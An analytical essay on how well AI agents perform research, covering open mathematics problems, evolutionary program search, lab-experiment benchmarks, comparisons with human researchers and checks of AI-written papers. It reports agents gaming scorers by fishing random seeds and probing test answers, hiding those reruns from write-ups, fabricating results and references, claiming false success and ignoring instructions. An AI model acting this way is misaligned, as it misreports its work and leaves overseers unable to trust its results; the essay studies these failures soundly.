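*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team ran its model on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. The model settled 13 of them, or 1.9%. For eight of the 13, it had found an existing solution in the literature, which leaves five new solutions, or 0.7%. Experts graded 200 candidate solutions. Of these, 137 were fundamentally wrong, and another 50 were technically correct but answered a misreading of the question or a trivial version of it. The experts therefore had to read about 15 candidates for each problem settled.

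OpenAI's models have since gone beyond obscure problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covers ten results from August 2026. All ten problems had been open for at least a decade, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*, and three were Erdős problems. OpenAI said finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000, apparently for all ten together, although Willison (2026) read this as the cost of each. He also noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried.

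A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumour that the number was about 500, which would make the success rate 2%. If that's right, and failures cost as much as successes, each result cost about $10,000 with failures included, or $100,000 on Willison's reading. The rise from 2% in August to 9% in October would fit Tao's expectation that better models make more problems solvable. However, the 2% figure is hearsay, and the two sets of problems were different.

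The October results don't seem to come only from the easiest problems. Leech and colleagues count 90 of them among the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. OpenAI's model succeeded on at least 18% of those it attempted from the 500, compared with about 8% of the rest. It may have been given more computing for important problems, as it probably was for the Riemann result, or it may have had more existing work to draw on. Either way, a problem's importance is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI.

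In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the full Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean community verified the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, on why this case is different. Earlier results left room to suspect that AI had solved only those famous problems that happened to suit it. People had named the Riemann hypothesis as a test of AI decades in advance, so nobody chose it after seeing which problems AI could solve. The proof is strong evidence of what the best systems can do, but it gives little information about a success rate, because it is one problem and the number of failed attempts on it is unknown.

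### Evolutionary program search

Before models could solve open problems from a single prompt, the main method was to generate huge numbers of programs and keep the best. FunSearch, the Google DeepMind system from the history of AutoML, worked like this:

1. A person wrote a program for the problem, with one short function left to improve, and a scorer to evaluate the result.
2. The system picked a couple of good earlier versions of the function from a database and put them in a prompt.
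3. A language model wrote a new version.
4. The scorer ran it. The system threw away versions that crashed or broke the rules and stored the others with their scores.

FunSearch divided its database into several separate populations, called islands. It periodically wiped out the worst half of the islands and restarted them with programs from the best half. It could therefore develop several approaches at once, unlike a hill-climbing research loop.

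FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points on a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. A search typically generated about a million programs. DeepMind estimated that repeating a search with an open model would cost $800 to $1,400, or about a tenth of a cent per program. Almost all the programs were useless, but this hardly mattered because a computer could generate and reject each one so cheaply.

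AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applied the same idea with stronger models. It could edit files with hundreds of lines of code, and an evaluation could take hours. It needed only thousands of generated programs, not millions. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. One of its new algorithms multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method used since 1969.

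AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The search tested candidate rules in a simulator, and later measurements confirmed that the gain transferred to the real machines. AlphaEvolve also made one important calculation in the training of Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The calculation therefore took up only about 5% of training time, so eliminating it entirely would have saved no more than that.

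The Gemini result is a small example of feedback, because AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini. A 1% saving makes the next model slightly cheaper to train, but it doesn't by itself make the next saving easier to find.

Newer systems search differently from FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. TTT-Discover, from January 2026, continues to train a language model while it works on a single problem. Its training favours the best candidates over the average, which addresses the loss of variety that Si and colleagues encountered. TTT-Discover made a GPU program used in AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, over 15% faster than the best human version. OpenAI's October release mostly did without an outer search. The model probably still tried and abandoned many ideas during its hours of reasoning, but these failures happened within each attempt and aren't counted. This accounts for much of the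 apparent rise from one success per million programs to one per eleven prompts.

### Choosing laboratory experiments

A laboratory experiment usually costs far more than running a short program, so an agent has to choose well from the start. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) tests this on six tasks from published studies in biology, chemistry and materials science. In each, the agent gets a list of hundreds or thousands of possible designs, such as enzyme variants or metal alloys. It orders measurements in three or four batches, seeing the results of each batch before choosing the next, and can measure at most 11% of the list in total.

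To pass, an agent has to measure enough good designs (the discovery test) and deliver a model that can rank designs it has never seen (the learning test). Ten combinations of model and agent software made three attempts at each task, for a total of 180 trials, and 51 of these (28%) passed both tests. GPT-6 Astra passed 72% of its trials, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed none.

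The failed trials were far from random guessing. By the second batch, agents in these trials were picking good designs 2.0 to 7.6 times as often as random choice would, depending on the task. Yet 95 of the 129 failed trials failed the discovery test. The numbers of good designs on each list show why this is possible:

| Task | Good designs on the list | Good designs needed to pass | Required multiple of the random rate |
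|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclease enzymes | 20% | 190 of 384 measured (49%) | 2.5 |
| Suzuki reaction conditions | 6% | 32 of 192 (17%) | 2.7 |
| Oxygen-evolution catalysts | 8% | 55 of 192 (29%) | 3.4 |
| Propylene catalysts | 2% | 7 of 60 (12%) | 6.1 |
| Biosensors | 9% | 21 of 30 (70%) | 8.2 |

The sixth task, on magnetic alloys, uses a different kind of score. An agent that did twice as well as random choice throughout would fail the other five. On the biosensor task, even doing 7.6 times as well wouldn't be enough. Early choices matter a lot on that task because the agent gets only 30 measurements. In the trials that passed, an average of 70% of the designs in the first batch were good. The failed trials reached that level only in the last batch, too late to make up the difference.

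Some agents found many good designs that were too similar to one another. In one nuclease trial, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 195 good designs, more than the 190 required, but they came from only 142 enzyme families, short of the required 175. For the magnetic alloys, good designs lie in two separate regions, and 9 of the 30 trials never reached the second. A research loop that keeps adjusting one model and never tries another has the same weakness.

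A scripted strategy that measures a broad sample and then concentrates on the promising areas passed all six tasks, which shows that the targets were achievable within the budget. This doesn't show that the strategy is better than the agents, because Wen and Liu set the pass marks so that it would succeed.

Weak models cost less per success before laboratory costs are included. GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1.38 per passed trial and GPT-6 Astra cost $14.63, but Luna passed only 28% of its trials. In a real laboratory, Luna would need between three and four sets of measurements per success, compared with about 1.4 for Astra. If a failed trial is worth nothing, Astra becomes the cheaper choice once a full set of measurements costs more than about $6, or roughly 4 cents per measurement, and almost any real experiment costs more than that.

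Five of the six tasks return measurements from the original studies, and the sixth uses a computer model of the catalysts, so the trials involved no new laboratory work. An order therefore never fails because of a contaminated sample or a broken instrument, as it might in practice. The agents may also have seen some of the published data in training.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

The table puts these figures next to those from model training.

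| Setting | One attempt | A success | Success rate | How one checks a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-training loops | One training run | A change the agent keeps | About 2.5–30% | Repeat runs on fresh seeds and data |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | One problem, mostly one prompt | A solution or partial progress | 9% (6% for full solutions) | Expert reading, or Lean and a check of the statement |
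| OpenAI, August 2026 | One problem | A new result | 2% (rumoured) | Lean and a check of the statement |
| Gemini on Erdős problems | One problem | A correct answer, new or already published | 1.9% (0.7% for new ones) | Expert reading and a literature search |
| FunSearch on cap sets | One program | A new record | At most about one in a million | Run the program |
| AlphaEvolve on mathematics | One problem, with thousands of programs | A new record | About 20% | Run the program |
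| Autonomous Science Bench | One set of 30–384 measurements | Passing both tests | 28% (0–72% by agent) | Automatic scoring |

FunSearch has the lowest success rate in the table and AlphaEvolve has one of the highest, though they use nearly the same method. The difference arises mostly because FunSearch's rate is per program and AlphaEvolve's is per problem. If AlphaEvolve needed, say, 5,000 programs per problem, its 20% would become one record per 25,000 programs. That would be about 40 times FunSearch's rate, rather than the 200,000 times that the table suggests.

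Partial credit can change a success rate almost as much. AlphaEvolve's rate rises from 20% to 95% if matching the best known result counts as a success. The Autonomous Science Bench requires a trial to pass two tests, and 63 of the 129 failed trials passed one of them. Counting those 63 as successes would raise the overall rate from 28% to 63%.

Success rates also depend on the choice of problems. DeepMind's researchers ran Gemini on every problem they could find that was labelled open, whereas AlphaEvolve's problems all had to have automatic scoring. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI gave a success rate of 45% in an earlier announcement, well above the 9% for October. The difference is more likely due to a wider and harder set of problems than to a decline in the model's mathematical ability within a few weeks.

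A random baseline in every field would make it easier to account for difficulty when comparing success rates. In the laboratory tasks, a 20% hit rate is no better than chance for nuclease enzymes but ten times the chance rate for propylene catalysts. Open problems in mathematics have no such baseline, because a random string of symbols is essentially never a valid proof.

A search can be worthwhile at a lower success rate when each candidate costs less to check. If an expert had spent one minute checking each of FunSearch's million programs, at $100 an hour, the search would have cost about $1.7 million instead of around $1,000. Gemini had a far higher success rate, with 13 successes among 200 graded candidates, but a specialist had to review each one.

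The rates also don't measure how much a success is worth. Before the October release, OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, using 10,000 agents, 88 hours and millions of dollars of computing. This would count as one success, the same as a special case of an obscure conjecture that took three hours. Mathematics has no common unit, like bits per byte, for calculating a yield per run.

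Comparisons within one setting are much more reliable than comparisons across settings. The ten agents in the Autonomous Science Bench faced the same tasks, budgets and pass marks, so the gap between 0% and 72% reflects real differences between them. However, each agent had only 18 trials, so the five-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 is a difference of one trial.

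## Tests against what human researchers achieved

Comparing an agent with people who worked on the same problem is fairer than measuring its gain over a baseline, which may have been weak. In early comparisons, the winner depended on how much time both had. On the seven research-engineering problems in METR's RE-Bench (2024), the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. In OpenAI's PaperBench (2025), agents had to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and the best agent scored about 21%.

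Those models are long out of date. Agents in 2026 have beaten people who spent hours or days on a problem with a clear score, but they haven't yet matched the research behind a good paper.

### Problems with a clear score

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast, which would cost $400 to $800 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier.

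The human figure is the time needed to reach a modest speed-up, and a person with several weeks might achieve a much larger one. The starting code also clearly had a lot of room for improvement. Companies have already tuned the code for their largest models, so a similar agent would gain much less there. AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini's training, for example, cut training time by 1%.

Anthropic's weak-to-strong project gave agents the research problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small model to teach a larger one to pick the better of two chat replies. They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered, where 0% means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher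 and 100% means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings and code, and recovered 97%. They used 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour. If both researchers worked seven eight-hour days, their time cost about $11,000 at $100 an hour. The agents therefore got a much better result but probably didn't save money.

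The comparison favours the agents, because the people only tuned methods from earlier papers while the agents could invent their own. One of the agents' simpler methods trains first on the examples the weak teacher was most confident about and then on all of them. It recovered 68% of the gap, three times the human result, which suggests the human baseline left plenty of room for improvement.

The agents could also submit an unlimited number of answers to the scoring program. Wen and colleagues say this effectively turned their test set into a validation set. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed.

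This makes the results on new data more informative than the 97%. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to maths and coding problems, re-tuning only the settings. The best method worked on both, and the other worked only on maths.

They also tried one method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4. The method estimates where the weak teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels, and it had recovered 78% of the gap in the small experiments. On Sonnet 4 it gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect they didn't draw out Sonnet's own judgements well enough, since they tried only one way of asking for them. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used in the search.

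Anthropic's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered more problems. It had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). Several public benchmarks measured each failure. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports three for privacy violations. Each agent worked in a research loop, and each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip.

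The agents reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' other abilities. The gains also transferred better than in the weak-to-strong project. The best methods helped on a benchmark that the agents hadn't optimised for, in simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger, though the gap in size to a leading company's largest models is much greater.

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The best agent methods did better. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve their results.

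The only available cost figures are secondhand, from SnipVote's *Anthropic’s AI improves 10 alignment benchmarks in 6 hours for $4/hr* (2026), which carries machine-written summaries of a TechCrunch report. According to the summaries, the model costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher, and the agents overtook the human proposals within six hours. On those figures, about $24 in model fees produced a better method than up to $1,200 of a researcher's time. Six hours of training on one chip at $3 an hour would add roughly $18. The full cost is higher if the winning method came from one of several agents.

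### A human method the agents had not seen

The people in these three tests had a week at most. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made the comparison harder by using the gain from a method in a published paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results of this evaluation, called InnovationEval.

Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Post-training improves a language model at particular tasks after it has learned to predict text. The human method for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $9,000 at $3 an hour, and had to do the whole project, from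 generating ideas to analysing the results.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique was practically useless, achieving 2% of SDPO's gain according to the full report (Owen 2026).

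Both agents also used luck to raise their scores, by rerunning nearly identical training runs. Their transcripts show that both had worked out that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out entirely, so a person had to check every result.

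While Epoch was finishing the project, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Both models' training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several poor results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original, so the agents struggled to make the idea work even when they had it.

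InnovationEval has so far compared agents with only one human method, SDPO, which was already known to succeed. Many research groups try to improve post-training, and their failures mostly go unpublished. Each agent's single campaign was therefore compared with a success picked from an unknown number of human attempts. A fairer test would give several human teams the same baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours, and most of them might also fall short of SDPO.

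Fable 5's result may also be a poor measure of its full ability. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic passes requests for help with training frontier language models to the weaker Opus 4.8. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic had previously made Fable 5 deliberately less effective on such requests without telling the user. If either restriction applied to Epoch's runs, the 2% partly reflects that restriction.

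### Two questions without a score

InnovationEval still gave agents a number to improve, whereas Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the main research questions from two papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public. An agent had to write its own paper answering each question, and one of the original paper's authors graded it as a conference reviewer would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

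One question was about the personas, or characters, that a language model can adopt, and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives inputs unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 for model fees, rented GPUs and internet access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. This was better than Kirgis and colleagues had expected. Before the test, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about errors predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

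The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to hand-picked or artificial data, a lack of new ideas, unclear writing and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. On the question about tables, the agent tried six signals from inside the model, found none that worked well, and wrote a paper arguing that looking inside the model had no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that conclusion a "huge leap".

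Both agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' early ones, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5 hours. The other agent rejected all six of its approaches in the first 14 hours and never went back to them, although it had about 110 hours left.

A separate reviewing agent rejected the two agents' drafts in all fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The two agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave minor complaints about as much weight as fatal ones. Both also ignored instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

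The personas agent spent about $1,000 on model fees and the other agent about $1,200, plus GPU costs. The agents produced a few minor findings that interested the original researchers. One was that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers didn't make it misbehave more broadly.

To check whether the agent software had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software for coding agents. This agent found a suitable real-world dataset, while the earlier one had mostly worked without one. It failed in otherwise similar ways, but the earlier agent had spent its money too slowly, and this one spent its $3,000 too fast, running out in just over two days.

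Two questions are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. I expect these biases to matter more for a borderline paper than for these two, since AI reviewers found many of the same faults.

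### What each result cost

The table compares the results with the human work they had to match. It includes TasteVal, a test of how well models design experiments, which may help explain why the agents did much better on some problems than others. A dash means the cost is unknown.

| Test | Human comparison | Agents' result | Agents' cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code speed | 4 times as fast, after 4–8 hours | About 52 times as fast | – |
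| Weak-to-strong | 23% of the gap, after two people's week | 97% | About $18,000 |
| Ten alignment failures | Methods from 28 people with up to 8 hours each | Better than the human methods | Perhaps $24 in model fees per failure, plus training |
| TasteVal | Best of at least two experts on each task | Same score with less than half the computing | $282 per run |
| InnovationEval | A published method | 15% and 2% of its gain | About $9,000 in GPU time per model |
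| Shadow evaluations | Two full research papers | Two rejections | $1,000–1,200 in model fees per paper, plus GPUs |

The agents' spending doesn't explain the pattern. InnovationEval cost far more per attempt than the alignment study, for a much worse result.

### Checkable goals or weak judgement

One explanation is that agents do well when they can check their own progress. Without a score after each experiment, an agent can build on a bad idea for days instead of dropping it after one try. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) therefore expect fast progress on goals that are easy to verify, such as making existing systems more efficient. They doubt that this would be enough for explosive progress in AI as a whole.

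The other explanation is that agents have weak research judgement, so they are poor at choosing which ideas to pursue, interpreting results and recognising when work is good enough. If the missing score is the main problem, agents could take over much more research once people turn it into measurable tasks. Weak judgement, however, should also cause agents to fail on measurable tasks that need a good idea.

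Opus 4.8's results are evidence that the type of task matters a lot. The agents that beat 28 researchers on alignment failures and the agents whose two papers the graders rejected both ran on this model, so a general lack of ability can't explain both results.

The first explanation doesn't fit InnovationEval well, because its agents had a clear goal and could measure their progress but still found nothing close to SDPO. Agents can use a score to pick the best idea they have tried, but they still have to think of better ones. The baseline was also strong, so there were fewer easy gains than in the weak-to-strong project.

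*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested judgement about experiments more directly. The model under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate agent, the same for everyone, writes the code. The eight unpublished tasks include choosing training data and fine-tuning a model, and each attempt has 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent and computing budget. The best human attempt on each task served as the baseline.

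The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 20 GPU-hours to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. Opus 4.8, which wrote the rejected papers, had a multiplier of 0.84, not significantly different from the best experts. This suggests it was quite good at choosing experiments when it had a score to guide it.

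Jaffe and Sherburn then hid the score on four of the tasks, so the models had to guess what the final test would measure and build their own checks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. This is the most direct evidence that agents depend on checkable goals, but it isn't strong. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts in the baseline could also still see the score, so nobody knows how much hiding it would have hurt them.

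TasteVal also shows where the models' judgement is weaker than the experts'. In the strongest human attempts, researchers first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed, and a research loop that skips such repeats accumulates false positives. Agents in the shadow evaluations also read too much into single results, but they made the opposite mistake and dropped good ideas after one weak experiment.

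Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final TasteVal submissions by novelty, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either. Most people and most of the better models combined known techniques. A 40-hour budget may be too small for invention, so TasteVal can't show whether agents are worse at it than people. The agents failed on InnovationEval, which did require an invention.

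In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton at Anthropic gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and had them choose one from each pair. Choosing between whole proposals is a different skill from choosing the next experiment, or from the pre-run selection that some loops use. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With 92 pairs, guessing would often score anywhere from 45% to 55%, so 60% is only just distinguishable from chance. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

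The correct answers in TASTE are experts' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which turned out better. Scores near chance are therefore not clear evidence of weak judgement. A model that disagrees with the experts might be right, although such scores give no particular reason to think so.

Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion as better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, this doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than a researcher. The improvement between the two models is more meaningful, since both faced the same moments.

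The two explanations partly overlap. A score reduces the need for judgement, because an agent can use it to decide which ideas to drop and when a result is good enough. With a score, the best agents choose experiments about as well as experts. They seem much worse at deciding what is worth studying or whether an answer would convince a specialist, and those mistakes can't be corrected easily in open-ended research. I think this combined explanation fits the evidence better than either one alone. It also means that better metrics would extend what agents can do, but someone would still have to judge which metrics to write.

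Agents can sometimes manage with only a little human direction, as one example from weak-to-strong research shows. Wen and colleagues gave nine agents each a different broad starting direction and ran another nine without one. The agents without directions soon converged on a few similar ideas, such as having the model train on its own answers, and made slower progress. The directions were deliberately vague, so they probably helped by keeping the search varied. Giving the agents a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance worked much worse.

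How long the humans worked could also explain some of the split. The agents beat people who spent hours or days, while the rejected papers competed with work that took months. Nobody has yet given people six days to answer the shadow-evaluation questions, or measured how far experts could get on the weak-to-strong problem in a few months. Either test would help separate the effect of time from the effect of having a score.

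Newer models may change these results quickly. On TasteVal, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every 15 months. The models are therefore improving much faster in how quickly they reach a good result than in how far they surpass it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models and more papers, which would show whether the improvement extends to questions without a score.

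## How many claimed results survive checking

When a research question has no score, an agent's output is a written claim, which counts as a hit only if it survives a check. Agents can write a full research paper for about $9. Researchers at Cornell University inspected 117 such papers in May 2026 and judged none good enough for a leading conference. In about 44 of them, the text didn't match the experiments.

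AI reviewers that read only the text are barely better than guessing at spotting such problems. Reviewers that also look at the code and raw results do much better, but people still have to decide what a result means.

### What a workshop acceptance shows

The Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities built The AI Scientist, which automated a machine-learning paper from the idea to the review. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe how the first version worked:

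1. A person supplied working code for a small training experiment.
2. A language model brainstormed ideas, rated each for interest, novelty and feasibility, and dropped any that were too similar to papers it found online.
3. A coding agent planned the experiments and ran up to five rounds of them, revising the plan after each result. If a run crashed, the agent had up to four attempts to repair it.
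4. The agent turned its notes and plots into a paper, section by section, and searched for related work to cite.
5. Another model reviewed the paper.

The system built by Lu and colleagues could write hundreds of papers in a week for less than $15 each. Its weak point was its automated reviewer. In a test on 500 conference submissions, the reviewer accepted 31% of the papers that people had rejected. The comparable figure for human reviewers, from an earlier conference experiment, was 17%.

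The next version, described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), wrote its own starting code and tried several variants of an experiment in parallel. It also repeated its best experiments with new random seeds and removed components to see whether they mattered. The team submitted three papers written by the system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference, with the organisers' permission. Reviewers knew that AI had written some of the 43 submissions but not which ones. One of the three scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned.

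Having one of three papers accepted at a workshop is weak evidence about the quality of the system's papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Even if each paper had only a 30% chance of acceptance, at least one of the three would be accepted about two times in three.

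People picked out the most promising outputs at each stage, so one in three isn't the system's success rate either. The team points out that the system would have produced the same papers without this filtering, but among others and at a greater total cost. But that total, including the time people spent sorting, is the search cost of an accepted paper.

The successful paper tested a penalty meant to help networks combine familiar parts in new ways, and found that it didn't help. The team's own review found possible overlap between datasets, inaccurate captions and an unclear account of which part of the network the penalty applied to. The team also concluded that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. So the system can write a paper that reviewers find interesting, but a workshop review doesn't establish that the finding is right.

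The team's newer automated reviewer isn't a good substitute. Among papers from 2025, it accepted 83% of those the conference had accepted and 52% of those the conference had rejected. If 5% of an agent's papers deserved acceptance, only about 8% of the papers that passed this reviewer would deserve it, by the same arithmetic as for false hits.

### Papers that look better than their experiments

The Cornell test is called ResearchArena. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three ordinary coding agents 13 computer science topics, with three attempts at each. Each agent had to find an idea, run the experiments and write the paper, following short guidelines. All the attempts together cost about $1,000.

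An AI reviewer first scored each paper from its text alone. Three agents then reviewed it with read-only access to the code and logs. Finally, two of the researchers compared the paper with the files.

| | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the text alone (out of 10) | 4.93 | 5.45 | 4.24 |
| Score with access to the code | 4.51 | 4.60 | 3.38 |
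| Text doesn't match the experiments | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| False or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Too little evidence | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Experiments don't follow the plan | 21% | 18% | 33% |
| Average time per paper | 6.8 hours | 13.0 hours | 4.1 hours |

Judging the text alone, the same reviewer scored Claude Code's papers about as high as human submissions to ICLR, which averaged 5.42. But this reviewer hardly distinguishes good papers from bad. It scored the human papers that ICLR accepted only 0.25 points higher than the ones ICLR rejected, while human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher.

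Scores fell for all three agents once the reviewers could see the code. Stricter reviewing may explain part of the fall, which can't be ruled out because no human papers went through this second review. ResearchArena also compared the numbers reported in the papers with the output files. This is stronger evidence because a match doesn't depend on how strict the reviewer is. Human papers also contain mismatches, but ResearchArena didn't measure how often.

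Zhang and colleagues sort the problems into three failure modes. The first is fabricated results, which includes settings that differ between the text and the code, invented results, baselines that the agent never ran, and false references, some of which cite real papers with the wrong details. The second is underpowered experiments, which offer too little evidence for the claim, for example because the agent used one small dataset or one random seed. The third is a plan/execution mismatch, in which the agent leaves out something it had planned, such as a comparison with an existing method.

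The agents failed in different ways. Codex reported its results most faithfully, but it planned only 5.7 experiments per paper and often described its work as a pilot study. Kimi Code planned 13.2 but spent the least time running them. Claude Code's papers were the least likely to be underpowered, but almost a third of them didn't match their experiments. Checking only for false numbers would therefore pass most of Codex's papers, including many that provide very little evidence.

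Zhang and colleagues had Codex repeat the eight topics that need a graphics processor on faster H100 chips, and its average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. They conclude that the bottleneck was the design of the experiments rather than computing power. This makes sense for an agent that plans few experiments, but they tested only Codex, on 24 papers, and a study that needs large training runs could still be limited by computing power.

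Other tests have found similar problems. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites work by Beel and colleagues in which 5 of 12 experiments failed to run and 4 of the 7 resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, agents tried four research ideas and only one succeeded. The agents sometimes declared success when they had obviously failed.

### A society of 936 agents

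The ResearchArena agents worked alone. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises the results of a much larger experiment, in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents shared their papers, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. About two thirds of them ran on Claude models. Together, the agents produced 936 studies, mostly on small open language models, so that others could check every result by running code.

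The agents linked 1.92 million reported figures to the output files behind them. When agents recomputed headline findings from these files, they reproduced every claim they tested. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 posted public corrections to their own work before publishing it, 32 in total. The laboratories gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, which suggests that the agents were under little pressure to find positive results.

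The journal's 1,408 reviews cost $52.65, or about 4 cents each. Reviewers that saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which stated the limitation. The agent editing the journal said that such reviewers "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

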